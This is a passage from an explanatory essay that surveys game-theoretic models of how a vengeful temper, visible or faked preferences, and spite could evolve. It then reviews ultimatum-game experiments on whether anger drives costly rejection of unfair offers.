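The first two ranges overlap because a partner also learns from being trusted. If only vengeful people trust on purpose, a truster who looks vengeful probably is, even where such people are rare. If nobody trusts on purpose, a truster who looks vengeful is more likely to be a calm person he has misread.

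When partners cooperate only with trusters who look vengeful, vengeful people earn more than calm ones, so their share grows. Once it passes 13.6 percent, this pattern breaks down, because so many of the people who trust are vengeful that a partner does better to cooperate even with one who looks calm. Above 75 percent, partners cooperate with everyone and only the vengeful lose by punishing accidents, so calm people earn more and the vengeful share shrinks. Between 13.6 and 75 percent, calm trusters trust only some of the time and earn zero on average. Vengeful trusters do at least as well, so their share tends to rise towards 75 percent again.

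### The two long-run equilibria

Friedman and Singh require that in a long-run equilibrium all surviving types get the same payoff and no other type could get a higher one. They find two such equilibria.

In one equilibrium, everyone is calm. Partners intend to betray anyone who trusts them, so nobody trusts on purpose and both sides lose the gains from cooperation. A vengeful person is too rare to change what partners expect, and revenge leaves her worse off whenever she trusts by accident and is betrayed, so her type dies out.

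In the other equilibrium, calm and vengeful people coexist, and all of them try to trust. Most partners cooperate whether the truster looks calm or vengeful, but a few betray anyone who looks calm. Calm people suffer more of these betrayals, and this loss cancels out what they save by never taking revenge.

The strength of the vengeful temper also adjusts. Partners recognise a stronger temper more easily, which prevents some betrayals, but it makes revenge more expensive when a betrayal happens anyway. Friedman and Singh assume that partners misread a temper of strength *v* with probability 0.5 × exp(−*kv*²), where a larger *k* means more accurate perception. A very weak temper is thus a coin toss, and an extreme one is unmistakable. Combining the best choice of *v* with equal payoffs for the two types gives the condition

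*kv*³ + 2*kv*² + 2 = 2 exp(*kv*²).

With *k* = 0.5, the positive solution is *v* ≈ 1.40, and partners misread about 19 percent of trusters. If *c* is again 0.5 and the mistake rate 5 percent, about 71 percent of trusters are vengeful, and about 8 percent of partners act on what they see. Both types of truster average about 0.75, compared with −0.045 when everyone is calm. The calm 29 percent also benefit because partners cannot be sure which type they face.

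When taking revenge hurts the avenger more, the vengeful share of the population rises, reaching about 92 percent at *c* = 1. Vengeful people still have a temper of 1.40, but they do only 1.4 units of harm instead of 2.8, so a partner must think revenge more likely before he will cooperate with someone who looks calm. When partners' perception is more accurate, vengeful people can manage with a milder temper, but this is so much harder to recognise that partners misread more of them.

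### What decides between them

The equilibrium a population reaches probably depends on where it starts. Friedman and Singh conjectured in 2002 that a population will end up calm and distrustful if most trusters are not very vengeful at first and most partners betray those who look calm. In the numerical example, partners cannot keep betraying everyone once more than 3.6 percent of trusters are vengeful. Between 0.2 and 3.6 percent, either pattern can persist for a while, and which one does depends on expectations as well as on the share of vengeful trusters.

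A few vengeful people help only if their tempers are already stronger than *c*. If everyone starts calm and tempers grow gradually, they first pass through the range in which a temper lowers its owner's payoff without deterring anyone. Friedman and Singh suggest that tempers may get past this range in small groups, where the same people meet again and even a weak temper can bring some benefit. A temper might grow there until it also works among strangers. They think this kind of change is mostly cultural, for example through family moral codes, while genes contribute a capacity for anger.

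The model's cooperative equilibrium has not been proved stable. In simulations, populations that start near it seem to stay close to it on average over time. That is encouraging, but it does not explain how a population of calm people would reach that equilibrium.

### How much depends on the assumptions

With *k* = 0.5, the cooperative equilibrium survives until people do the wrong thing about 23 percent of the time. With *k* = 0.1, which makes perception less accurate, the limit is about 13 percent. The equilibrium is more sensitive to how quickly perception improves as tempers get stronger. It disappears when Friedman and Singh use a different formula, 1/(2 + *kv*), in which even very vengeful people are fairly often mistaken for calm ones. A stronger temper then no longer prevents enough betrayals to make up for the losses it brings. Güth and Kliemt (2004), in *The Evolution of Trust(worthiness)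 in the Net*, likewise conclude that trustworthiness survives in large populations only if others can detect it. A calm person who could pass for vengeful would also do very well, and Friedman and Singh leave that problem open for large populations.

The equilibrium temper of 1.40 is less secure than they claim. They define it as the value with the highest payoff among all tempers from *c* upwards, but they prove only that small changes from it don't raise the payoff. In the example with *k* = 0.5, their own formula gives a truster with *v* = 0.5 an average payoff of 0.757, against 0.746 at *v* = 1.40. She loses much less when she takes revenge, and partners still take her for vengeful 56 percent of the time. So vengeful people at 1.40 could resist slightly milder ones and still lose ground to much milder ones.

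The trouble comes from the formula for misreading, which implies that partners take someone with almost no temper for vengeful half the time. Yet in the same example, Friedman and Singh assume that partners take someone with no temper at all for vengeful only 19 percent of the time. A slight temper therefore makes a person look much more dangerous than she is. A better formula might remove this advantage, but for now the model gives firmer support to the claim that a strong temper can beat a slightly weaker one than to the claim that it beats all weaker ones.

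The avenger also punishes accidents as betrayals, so the man who overslept is treated exactly like a cheat. These punishments account for most of what she loses through her temper in the cooperative equilibrium. Someone who could recognise an accident and let it go would lose less and keep most of the deterrence. The model also ends with her revenge, so it leaves out the losses from any feud that follows.

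Finally, people bring the same temper to many different games. In *Reciprocity*, Berninghaus, Korth and Napel (2007) model agents who play a mixture of ultimatum games and dictator games and must have the same preferences in both. In a dictator game, one player divides the money and the other has no say. The agents evolve a strong preference for answering kindness with kindness and harm with harm, but little interest in equality for its own sake. This fits the idea that a taste for retaliation survives because of how others respond to it. A responder who can reject an offer gives the proposer a reason to be generous, while someone who merely likes equality gives money away in the dictator game and gets nothing in return.

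### Revenge that pays by hurting rivals

In Friedman and Singh's large population, one person's revenge does not noticeably affect everyone else's average payoff. Huck and Oechssler studied small populations, where it does. They used a simplified ultimatum game in which the proposer divides a sum of 2 by offering either half or a small amount *ε*. Calm responders accept either offer, while vengeful ones reject the small one. Everyone knows how many players are vengeful, but nobody can tell which ones.

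Each player meets every other player twice, once as proposer and once as responder. Suppose *ε* is 0.1 and only one player is vengeful, so all proposers make the small offer.

| Number of players | Avenger's total | Each calm player's total | Everyone's total if all were calm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 17.1 | 16.1 | 18 |
| 30 | 55.1 | 56.1 | 58 |

In the group of ten, the avenger rejects nine offers of 0.1 and loses the 0.9 she would have received if she had been calm. Each of the other nine loses the 1.9 he would have kept if she had accepted. Selection depends on relative payoffs, so she benefits from losing less than they do. In the group of thirty, she rejects 29 offers and loses 2.9, while each of the others still loses only 1.9 by meeting her.

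In general, a calm proposer meets one more avenger than a vengeful proposer does, because an avenger never makes an offer to herself. He loses 2 − *ε* in that extra meeting. In a population of *N*, the avenger gives up *ε* in each of *N* − 1 meetings when all proposers make the small offer. She does better than he does if (*N* − 1)*ε* < 2 − *ε*, or *N* < 2/*ε*. With *ε* = 0.1, the population must have fewer than 20 players.

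Below that size, vengeful players spread until they make up roughly half the population. Small offers are then no longer profitable, so everyone offers half and there is nothing to punish. From then on, calm and vengeful players earn the same, and some calm players can remain.

The total population can be much larger if people interact only within groups smaller than 2/*ε* and groups split when they reach that limit. Huck and Oechssler prove that, when changes of type or group are very rare, nearly all offers are fair in the long run, whatever the starting point. If groups can be larger, some may settle on fair offers while others consist entirely of calm players who make small offers. Friedman and Singh left open how a calm population could change, but in Huck and Oechssler's small groups a single avenger is enough to start the change.

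The result also depends on proposers responding to the number of avengers. When Huck and Oechssler had players inherit fixed strategies rather than preferences, unfair offers prevailed instead. In a population that makes only fair offers, players who would accept anything lose nothing, so their numbers can drift upwards until unfair offers earn more than fair ones. With inherited preferences, this drift soon gives avengers the advantage again, and proposers return to fair offers once there are enough avengers to make that worthwhile. With fixed strategies, a population of unfair proposers cannot return to fair offers until a player appears whose new strategy is to make them.

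The condition *N* < 2/*ε* limits how much real bargaining the model can explain. If the small offer is 1 percent of the total, a group can have up to 99 members. If it is a quarter, the limit is three. Yet in the experiments that Huck and Oechssler set out to explain, responders rejected more than half of the offers below a quarter. A taste for rejecting trivial offers could have evolved because rejection hurts rivals, and people might then carry that taste into situations where it doesn't benefit them, as Huck and Oechssler suggest. But in groups of more than a few people, an avenger who rejects offers of nearly a quarter benefits only if she gains in some other way, such as through better offers from proposers who can recognise her temper.

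## Models in which temper is hidden or faked

Avengers in larger groups gain only if other people recognise their temper and treat them better for it. Economists have worked out what happens when everyone can see everyone else's preferences, when nobody can, and when calm people learn to look vengeful.

### When nobody can see a temper

Ok and Vega-Redondo (2001) and Ely and Yilankaya (2001) found that in populations where preferences are invisible, people who simply maximize their material payoff can do as well as anyone else. Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007) let every possible utility function compete and found similarly that, when preferences are hidden, a stable population plays a Nash equilibrium of the material game, in which nobody could raise her material payoff by changing only her own strategy.

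Suppose that everyone in a population feels compelled to do something that lowers their material payoff. A newcomer without the compulsion takes the more profitable action instead. The others can't tell that she is different, so they treat her like everyone else. She therefore keeps the whole gain, and her type spreads.

This does not eliminate every hidden temper. If all proposers in the ten-dollar game offer $4 because they expect responders to reject anything lower, no proposer or responder can earn more by changing. That is a Nash equilibrium, although backward induction rules it out when responders care only about money. The angry responders never reject anything, so they earn the same $4 as the calm ones. But if proposers occasionally make a low offer by mistake, the angry responders reject it and earn less than the calm ones. Their share of the population can then shrink until proposers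 do better by offering everyone $1.

### When everybody can see it

Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya found that when people can see each other's preferences, a stable outcome has to be efficient, meaning here that two people of the same type could not both earn more by behaving differently. The explanation is the secret handshake, an argument that the economist Arthur Robson published in 1990.

In the prisoner's dilemma from the dispute over Frank's theory, two defectors get 1 point each and two cooperators get 3. Suppose a few mutants who can recognise each other appear in a population of defectors. They defect against everyone else and get 1, as the rest of the population does, but they cooperate with each other and get 3. However rare they are, they average more than 1, so they spread.

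When temper is visible, the theorem rules out a population in which offers are widely rejected, but it does not determine how the players split the money. Every accepted offer in the ten-dollar game distributes the full $10, so a population in which responders accept $1 is as efficient as one in which they get $4. The angry responder gets a larger share only because a proposer who sees her temper has a reason to offer more.

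### Preferences that are partly visible

Real tempers are partly visible, and in that case the requirements of efficiency and Nash equilibrium can conflict. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, mutual cooperation is efficient but is not a Nash equilibrium, and the only Nash equilibrium, mutual defection, is inefficient. Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007) point out in *The dynamic evolution of preferences* that this conflict makes it hard to guarantee that Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya's model has any stable outcome when preferences are partly visible.

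Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel also proved a result much more favourable to distorted preferences. In *What to maximize if you must* (2007), they studied games in which players choose from a continuous range, such as how much to produce, and can see each other's preferences. In almost every such game, and for almost every way of distorting a player's aims, some amount of the distortion raises his material payoff, so selection won't produce a population of pure payoff maximizers.

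For example, two bakers sell at the same market. Each tray earns its owner 10, minus the number of trays he brings and half the number his rival brings. If both judge this correctly, each brings 4 trays and earns 16. Suppose one of them thinks the 10 is 10.1. If his rival kept bringing 4 trays, he would bring 4.05 and lose 0.0025. But the rival sees his overconfidence, expects him to bring more, and so brings slightly less, which leaves the overconfident baker with 16.02. A small departure from the best choice reduces his earnings very little, because they are nearly flat around their peak, while the rival's reaction raises them roughly in proportion to the departure.

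In this example, the size of the overestimate that survives selection depends on how often people see each other's preferences. By Heifetz and colleagues' formula, it is 0.53 if they always see them, 0.26 if they see them half the time, 0.05 if they see them in one meeting out of ten, and zero only if they never do. They also show that overconfidence survives when players see each other's preferences with random error. They prove this for only one example, because games with such errors typically have many neighbouring equilibria and the theory does not predict which one people will play.

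The theorem supports the case for anger less than it may seem to. A baker can bring slightly less bread, but the partner in Friedman and Singh's trust game can only cooperate or betray, so a slightly vengeful truster does not make the partner slightly more cooperative. Heifetz and colleagues say their method is unsuitable for games with a finite number of actions.

### How a weak temper could grow

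Revenge deters nobody when the strength of a temper, *v*, is below *c*, the truster's cost per unit of harm. A temper that grows in small steps must first get past this range. Friedman and Singh (2004) call this the threshold problem in *Vengefulness Evolves in Small Groups*.

Their answer is that people in small groups meet again. Suppose the truster and her partner swap roles from time to time and a betrayal ends their dealings. Let *δ* be how much the partner values a payoff at the next meeting compared with the same payoff today, which is less when that meeting is unlikely or far off. Cooperating brings him 1 now and 1 at every later meeting, which is worth 1/(1 − *δ*) in total. Betraying her brings him 2 − *v*/*c* now and nothing afterwards. He does better to cooperate if

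*δ* > (*c* − *v*)/(2*c* − *v*).

With *c* = 0.5, a calm truster is safe only from partners whose *δ* is above 0.5. A temper of 0.2 lowers this limit to 0.375, and a temper of 0.4 to about 0.17. Each small increase in her temper can make her safe from a few more partners, and this benefit may outweigh the harm from the extra revenge she takes after accidents.

Whether a weak temper helps depends on who belongs to the group. If everyone's *δ* is above 0.5, partners already cooperate with calm people, and a temper is only a burden. If everyone's *δ* is close to zero, repetition makes no difference. A weak temper helps most among people who deal with each other fairly often, but not often enough for the prospect of future dealings to keep them honest.

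Gossip also lowers *c* within the group. A victim can warn her neighbours about a cheat instead of hurting the cheat herself, and they take their business elsewhere at little cost. Even a moderate temper may then exceed *c*.

### Calm people who look vengeful

Once vengeful people are common enough for others to treat them carefully, people who aren't vengeful can benefit from appearing to be. Friedman and Singh compare this to the mimicry of monarch butterflies, which feed on toxic milkweed and taste so bad that birds learn to leave them alone. The viceroy, an unrelated butterfly, has nearly the same markings and shares the protection without eating milkweed.

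In the numerical example from the 2009 vengeance model, people make mistakes 5 percent of the time and vengeful trusters have a temper (*v*) of 2. When partners always try to cooperate, a vengeful truster averages 0.76 and a calm one averages 0.855. A perfect mimic would also average 0.855. If partners recognised her as calm and tried to betray her, she would average slightly less than zero. Friedman and Singh give the mimic's advantage over a real avenger as about (1 + *v*) times the mistake rate, or 0.15 here. That is too high, because it includes the loss from being betrayed, which the mimic also suffers. She saves only the cost of revenge, so her advantage is closer to 0.1, which is still enough for mimics to spread.

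Mimics have limited success. When viceroys become common, hungry birds find it worthwhile to taste a butterfly and spit it out if it is nasty. Both kinds can then coexist, provided that monarchs survive the tasting. Similarly, a cheat can test people who look fierce by cheating them. He soon finds out who was pretending, but the real avengers lose something by taking the revenge that teaches him.

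Faking may also harm the faker. As Heifetz and colleagues retell it, Frank suggested that someone able to control his blushes would have less automatic reactions in general, and so would respond more slowly to predators and enemies. In one version of the bakers' game, they lower a player's payoff more the further his display is from his true disposition. Overconfidence still survives in that version, but if displays carried no penalty, rivals would ignore them.

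### Borrowing the reputation of a group

A mimic will not fool her neighbours for long, because they see what she does when someone cheats her. Outsiders may meet her only once, so she can fool them more easily, and her dealings with all outsiders together can matter a great deal to her. Friedman and Singh assume that outsiders can tell which group she belongs to and know that group's reputation. Each member would then prefer to leave wrongs unpunished and rely on the others to maintain the reputation, but if they all did so, the group would lose it.

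They propose status as the solution. The group has a norm for how vengeful its members should be towards outsiders who wrong them, and anyone who departs from it loses standing, and with it first choice of things like marriage partners, home sites and fishing holes. Punishing members can require little sacrifice or even be profitable. Elinor Ostrom told Friedman about villages in Nepal that lock up cows caught grazing in the wrong place and keep the milk until the owner pays a fine.

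In the model, a member whose temper is *v* when the norm is *n* loses (*v* − *n*)²/(2*t*) in status, where *t* measures the group's tolerance. Suppose the norm is 3 and *t* is 1. After a betrayal, a member who takes no revenge loses 4.5 in status. If she follows the norm exactly, she loses 3 by taking revenge. Her total loss is smallest, at 2.5, when her temper is 2, because she then loses 2 by taking revenge and 0.5 in status. In general, members fall short of the norm by *t*, so they take less revenge than their group preaches.

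This explains how a group can get its members to be more vengeful than suits them individually. Friedman and Singh also claim that competition between groups pushes the norm towards the level that is best for the group, but their mathematics is wrong. They look for the level of temper at which a small change makes no difference to the average payoff, but with their formula for how often outsiders misread tempers, the average payoff is at a minimum there, not a maximum.

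Suppose outsiders misread a temper of *v* with probability 0.5 × exp(−*v*/4) and betray anyone they take for calm. The supposed best temper is then 2. If nobody makes other mistakes, members with that temper have an average payoff of −0.21, compared with −0.17 for a temper of 1 and −0.10 for a temper of 4, so groups would move away from 2 in either direction. Status can enforce a norm, but this model does not establish which norm groups will adopt.

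Mimicry can also reappear between groups. Friedman and Singh describe how codes of dress and bodily decoration in Indian villages stopped lower castes from passing as higher ones. These codes are much harder to enforce among strangers in a city, where people more often claim a higher caste than their own. A group with a fearsome reputation may therefore have to punish impostors as well as the people who wrong it, or adopt marks that are painful to copy, such as tattoos.

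### Deception that evolves too

All these models fix how well people can read each other. Heller and Mohlin (2019), in *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences*, let that ability evolve along with preferences. Each person has a utility function and a level of cognitive sophistication, and higher levels reduce fitness more. When two people of different levels meet, the more sophisticated one has some chance of deceiving the other. If she succeeds, she sees his preferences perfectly and can make him believe anything about what she will do. Otherwise, both see each other's preferences and play a Nash equilibrium based on them.

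Heller and Mohlin find that even with liars present, any stable outcome is efficient, apart from special cases such as zero-sum games. People of the same level can always read each other, so mutants can still use the secret handshake among themselves.

But efficient outcomes are not always stable. In the prisoner's dilemma above, someone who defects against a cooperator gets 4 instead of 3, a gain of 1. Suppose the only available improvement in sophistication lowers her payoff by 0.3 and succeeds against the least sophisticated people a quarter of the time. Her average gain from defecting is then 0.25, which is less than 0.3, so cooperation is stable. If it succeeds half the time, her average gain is 0.5 and liars invade.

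Heller and Mohlin express this as an effective cost of deception, which is the lowest ratio of a level's cost to its chance of success. The effective cost is 1.2 in the first case and 0.6 in the second, and cooperation is stable only if this cost exceeds the gain of 1. If it is below 1, the game has no stable outcome, because mutual defection is inefficient and therefore also unstable.

For anger, this changes the question from whether people can fake a temper to how much effort faking takes and how often it works. The answer still depends on equals being able to read each other. The model also assumes that people who lie well are equally good at spotting lies, but a practised bully might be good at looking furious and very bad at judging other people's anger.

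### Choosing whom to deal with

The models so far mostly match people at random. If cheats can choose their victims, they will avoid anyone who looks vengeful, and Frank suggested that a temper could do its owner more good than harm in this way. Friedman and Singh object that this ignores mimicry, since a calm person who looked vengeful would scare off the same cheats.

Honest people may also avoid a vengeful truster. Take a partner who always means to cooperate but betrays by accident 5 percent of the time. He earns 1 when he cooperates and 2 when he betrays, so he averages 1.05 with a calm truster. A vengeful truster takes 4 from him after each betrayal, which lowers his average to 0.85. If he can choose, he will prefer the calm one.

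Calm people who are free to leave also have a threat that harms them less than revenge would. In a 1996 model by the economist Robert Rosenthal, some players trust but verify. They give up some of their payoff to check what their partner did, and they shun him if he cheated. This protects them from further losses, so for suitable payoffs it leaves them better off. Friedman and Singh point out that Rosenthal's result would not hold if punishing brought the punisher only a loss, as revenge does in their own model. Where people can easily find someone else to deal with, walking away may therefore make anger much less necessary.

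Partner choice could still help hidden tempers if it brings similar people together. Heller and Mohlin cite Bergstrom (1995) and Alger and Weibull (2013) for the result that selection can favour preferences other than payoff maximization, even completely invisible ones, when people tend to meet others like themselves.

The vengeance model's figures roughly illustrate how this could work for revenge. Suppose that 80 percent of the trusters in one village are vengeful, and that all those in another village of the same size are calm. In the first village, vengeful trusters average 0.76 and calm ones 0.855. In the second, partners betray everyone, and trusters average −0.045. Across both villages, calm trusters average only about 0.1, so vengeful people do better overall despite doing worse than their calm neighbours.

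But the advantage fades as calm people multiply in the first village. It lasts only if villages keep breaking up and re-forming with very different mixtures of people. Friedman and Singh think this is implausible as a genetic explanation of human cooperation, though customs might spread this way.

### Commitment without any special preference

Even when preferences are visible and nobody fakes a temper, people with a temper compete with people who commit to a fixed action whatever the other person's preferences are. The earlier models exclude such commitments by assuming that everyone chooses the best response to what they expect the other person to do. DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton include them in *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*. Everyone knows about the commitment beforehand, much as the seller knew about the bet made by Schelling's house buyer.

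They use a game in which two players each choose a level of activity, *a*. Player 1's material payoff is

*a*₁(*κa*₂ + *m* − *a*₁),

and player 2's is the same with the labels swapped. The number *κ* says how one player's activity affects the return on the other's. When it is positive they help each other, and when it is negative they get in each other's way. The bakers were playing this game with *m* = 10 and *κ* = −0.5.

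Each player maximizes her own payoff plus some weight times the other's. Alex Possajennikov showed in 2000 that when players know each other's weights and respond optimally, the only evolutionarily stable weight is *κ*/(2 − *κ*). The payoffs below use *m* = 10.

| *κ* | Stable weight on the other's payoff | Each earns if both weights are 0 | Each earns at the stable weight | Most that both can earn |
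|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1/3 | 44.4 | 46.9 | 50 |
| −1 | −1/3 | 11.1 | 9.4 | 12.5 |

With a weight of −1/3, a player will give up 1 to make the other lose more than 3. Such spite makes everyone poorer once they all have it, but the first person to acquire it gains. If *κ* is −1 and a spiteful baker meets a selfish one, she brings 4 trays instead of 3⅓, and he cuts back to 3 because the market is crowded. She earns 12 and he earns 9. Heifetz and colleagues prove that a population starting with every weight from −1 to 1 ends up at the stable one when *κ* is nonzero and between −0.4 and 0.5. For the two values of *κ* in the table, they prove only that a population already at the stable weight stays there.

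The spiteful baker profits because her rival backs down. If he is committed to 3⅓ trays, her spite makes her bring 3.9, and she earns 10.8 when she could have earned 11.1. Spiteful bakers therefore can't exploit a population committed to 3⅓ trays. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, once fixed actions are possible, no strategy is strictly evolutionarily stable. In a population of spiteful bakers, who bring 3.75 trays each, a baker who always brings 3.75 without caring about anyone does exactly as well as the others, so nothing stops her type from becoming more common.

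Suppose the effort of thinking lowers a baker's payoff, even slightly. Working out the best response to each rival takes more effort than always bringing the same number of trays, so bakers with fixed habits now do slightly better than spiteful ones. But a habit of bringing 3.75 trays doesn't last either, because the best response to it is about 3.1. Only 3⅓, the number purely selfish bakers would bring, is a best response to itself. DiGiovanni and colleagues show that always bringing this number is the only stable strategy when thinking lowers payoffs, so the spiteful preference disappears.

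### Why many games may bring the preference back

People play many different games, and it takes effort to learn a separate habit for each one and apply it correctly. Someone who gives other people's payoffs a single weight can use that weight in every game. DiGiovanni and colleagues simulated this trade-off with ten players facing two versions of the game. In each of thirty rounds, every player switched strategies, usually to the best response to a randomly chosen member of the population and occasionally to a random strategy. Each separate number that a strategy had to store reduced the player's payoff, and calculating best responses reduced it by a tiny extra amount.

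When the fee per number was high enough, players with a single weight took over. They became altruistic or spiteful if at least one of the games had a strong enough effect in that direction. The game with the stronger effect could determine the direction even if it was rarely played. With *κ* = −0.75 in one game and 0.05 in the other, playing the first about a tenth of the time was enough to make the population roughly as spiteful as it ever became. But if the two games were similar, a single fixed action did well enough in both and incurred a lower fee.

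DiGiovanni and colleagues chose about the smallest fee that still produced this result. The simulations therefore show that complexity costs could restore such preferences, but not that real costs are large enough to do so. A fee of 0.0015 per number was enough when *κ* was 0.5 in one game and −0.5 in the other. That is less than 1 percent of what a selfish player earns in either game, but 150 times the fee for calculating best responses. At intermediate fees, the population often kept switching between selfish calculation and fixed habits.

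Penalties for complexity also weaken the secret handshake. A mutant who copies the natives when she meets them and cooperates with her own kind needs a more complicated strategy than someone who always does the same thing. DiGiovanni and colleagues show that if complexity carries any penalty, she can't invade a population with the selfish fixed habit in a single game, even if that habit is inefficient. For many games, they only conjecture that a large enough penalty would give results similar to those of their simulations, in which players with a single weight took over. The theorem that visible preferences lead to efficiency therefore relies on complicated strategies carrying no penalty.

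### Spite and retaliation

The weight of −1/3 in the bakers' game represents what Hirshleifer called malevolence, not anger, because it applies to a rival whether or not he has done anything wrong. None of the game's other preferences is anger either. The spiteful baker profits because she brings extra bread and her rival brings less in response, not because she deters him from anything.

Retaliation depends on the rival's conduct. With *κ* = −1, both bakers would earn 12.5 if each brought only 2.5 trays, but either could then raise his own earnings to 14.1 by bringing 3.75. Suppose one baker bears her rival no ill will if he keeps to 2.5, but gets angry enough to destroy 2 of his earnings if he brings more. Bringing more would raise his earnings by less than 1.6 before she destroyed 2, so he keeps to 2.5 if he knows about her temper. They both earn 12.5, while two spiteful bakers earn 9.4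 each.

Her temper requires another move after the trays arrive, and the original game has none. It also has problems that spite avoids, because a mild temper would deter nobody and a convincing scowl would work as well as a real temper. So the stability of spite is not evidence that vengefulness would be stable.

Penalties on complexity could favour anger or count against it. "Hurt whoever wrongs me" is a single rule that covers bread, briefcases and insults, so an angry person doesn't have to learn a separate threat for each. But she has to know what counts as a wrong in each case. DiGiovanni and colleagues make this point about strategies that punish both cheats and people who fail to punish cheats, which require a sophisticated understanding of what counts as cooperation and punishment in every new game. A spiteful person doesn't need that knowledge because she treats everyone the same.

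## Experiments on whether anger drives costly rejection

The models do not show whether real people have such a temper. The ultimatum game is a convenient way to test this, because a responder who rejects an offer gives up a known sum of money, usually in an anonymous game with someone she will never deal with again.

Werner Güth, Rolf Schmittberger and Bernd Schwarze ran the first ultimatum experiment in 1982, and many others have repeated it since. *Coupling and Decoupling of Unfairness and Anger in Ultimatum Bargaining* (Srivastava, Espinoza and Fedorikhin, 2009) reports that proposers typically offer about 30 to 40 percent of the money, that an equal split is often the most common offer, and that responders typically reject offers below 25 percent.

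Proposers also seem to expect rejections. Buskens, Kovacic and colleagues (2023) point out in *Social preferences trump emotions in human responses to unfair offers* that proposers offer more in ultimatum games than in dictator games, where the other player cannot reject the offer. So some of their apparent generosity is probably caution, and responders get better offers without having to announce a threat.

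### Larger sums

Refusing $2 costs a responder little. Earlier experimenters had raised the total from $10 to $100 with little effect on rejections, but their proposers made few very low offers for responders to reject. For *Stakes Matter in Ultimatum Games*, Andersen, Ertaç and colleagues (2011) ran the game in villages in Northeast India with totals from 20 to 20,000 rupees, and designed it to encourage low offers.

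*On Varying the Stakes in Ultimatum Games (2011)* (2015), a blogger's summary of the study, reports that responders rejected only one of 24 offers when the total was roughly a year's income, the largest amount used. When the total was about a month's income, the next largest amount, they still rejected more than a quarter of offers.

With only 24 offers, the true rejection rate at the highest stakes could be as high as about 20 percent. But a limited temper would produce some decline in rejections as the stakes rise. The angry responder in the ten-dollar game got satisfaction worth $3.50 from rejecting a low offer. If it were still worth $3.50 when the total was $1,000, she would accept $10. Her temper protects large sums only if the satisfaction grows with them. In these villages it apparently grew enough for some people to refuse part of a month's income, but seldom part of a year's. Proposers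 offered a smaller share as the total rose, which makes sense if they expected fewer rejections.

### Anger, or a dislike of unequal shares

In a 1995 experiment by Sally Blount, responders were more willing to accept a small offer from a random device than from a person. This counts against the view that responders reject low offers only out of a calm dislike of unequal shares. Pillutla and Murnighan (1996), in *Unfairness, Anger, and Spite*, similarly found that rejections were most common when responders could judge an offer's fairness and hold the proposer responsible for it. Hirshleifer thought anger had to depend on conduct in this way in order to deter.

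Pillutla and Murnighan found that anger explained rejections better than perceived unfairness did. Srivastava and colleagues doubt the measurement because responders described their feelings in their own words before deciding. Someone who has just written that an offer is outrageous may feel obliged to refuse it.

Srivastava and colleagues gave each of 141 students a handwritten offer of $2 or $4 out of $10, supposedly from another student. The students decided whether to accept before rating their feelings.

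| Offer | Rejections | Average anger (1 to 7) | Average fairness (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | 41 of 72 (57%) | 4.78 | 1.76 |
| $4 | 13 of 69 (19%) | 2.84 | 3.81 |

Angrier students rejected more often, and once the researchers controlled for anger, the size of the offer no longer helped predict who would reject. But asking about anger after the decision has a drawback too, because a student who has just given up $2 may report anger to justify it.

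Better evidence comes from two further studies in which the same researchers led some responders to blame their anger on something unrelated to the offer. These responders rejected fewer unfair offers, although they judged them just as unfair. Leading people to blame sadness on something else had no such effect. If judging an offer unfair were enough to produce rejection, what people blamed their anger on should not have mattered. *Communicating emotions, but not expressing them privately, reduces moral punishment* reports that other researchers have made people angry beforehand and found that they then punished more.

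Brain scans provide less specific evidence about anger. In 2003 Alan Sanfey and colleagues found that unfair offers increased activity in the anterior insula, which researchers often link to anger and disgust. The activity was stronger when the responder went on to reject the offer. Srivastava and colleagues object that such measurements can't identify a particular emotion.

Responders also reject offers less often when they believe they are playing against a computer, as *An evaluation of the Ultimatum Game as a measure of irritability* notes. They have less reason to be angry at a computer, but they also can't punish it, since it has no use for the money. The comparison therefore can't separate anger from a calm wish to punish.

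### A chance to complain

Xiao and Houser (2005), in *Emotion expression in human punishment behavior*, asked whether responders reject partly because they have no other way to show what they feel. In their experiment, 62 pairs of students played the ordinary game for $20. In another 86 pairs, the responder could also write the proposer a note, which arrived with her decision. The note could not get her a better offer, because the proposer had already made his offer and they played only once.

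Without notes, responders rejected 12 of the 20 offers of $4 or less; with notes, they rejected 6 of 19. Independent readers classed the notes from 15 of those 19 responders as negative. One responder took the money and wrote, "You are lucky I'm broke!" Another called the proposer selfish and claimed to prefer getting nothing, but took the $4.

The result is statistically fairly weak. Xiao and Houser report a *p* value of 0.04 from a one-tailed test, which can detect only a fall in rejections. A two-tailed test, which can also detect a rise, would give about 0.08.

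If the effect is real, anger is a weaker deterrent to low offers when responders can complain. Without notes, responders rejected half of the $4 offers, so a proposer who made one averaged $8. He could have earned $10 by offering half, since responders accepted every equal split. With notes, they rejected only a fifth of the $4 offers, which raised the proposer's average to $12.80. The free chance to complain thus made a $4 offer more profitable than an equal split, although proposers did not offer less in response.

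Xiao and Houser suggest several reasons why complaining might help. It may relieve the responder's feelings, serve as a milder punishment, or show that taking the money does not mean she accepts an inferior position. *Communicating emotions* reports a prisoner's dilemma experiment in which players punished less only when they could tell the other player how they felt. This suggests that relief is not enough, since complaining to anyone should provide it. However, Samahita (2017) found that responders accepted unfair offers slightly more often when they could express their feelings to an experimenter. A private outlet may therefore have some effect, but complaining to the offender probably has more.

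### When rejecting does the proposer no harm

Some rejection is calculated. In *The Effect of Impression Formation on Rejection in the Ultimatum Game*, Tham, Hashimoto and Karasawa (2021) had 199 people in Japan play ten rounds online against a program that they believed was another person. The program usually kept 800 of 1,000 coins. Participants who believed that their rejections could influence later offers rejected unfair offers more often than those who believed that the proposer had fixed all ten offers in advance. A patient person who wasn't prone to anger might also reject more often when doing so could improve later offers.

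Playing only once removes that motive, but a responder who rejects still takes the proposer's money away. The psychologist Toshio Yamagishi and his colleagues removed this effect too in *The private rejection of unfair offers and emotional commitment* (2009). They used an impunity game, in which the responder can refuse her own share but the proposer still keeps his. Suppose he keeps 800 yen and offers her 200. If she rejects, she gets nothing and he still has 800, so she has made the outcome more unequal at her own expense. In a private version, he never learns what she did.

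Responders rejected 60 to 70 percent of unfair offers in the ordinary ultimatum game and 30 to 40 percent in the impunity game. They rejected at a similar rate in the private version.

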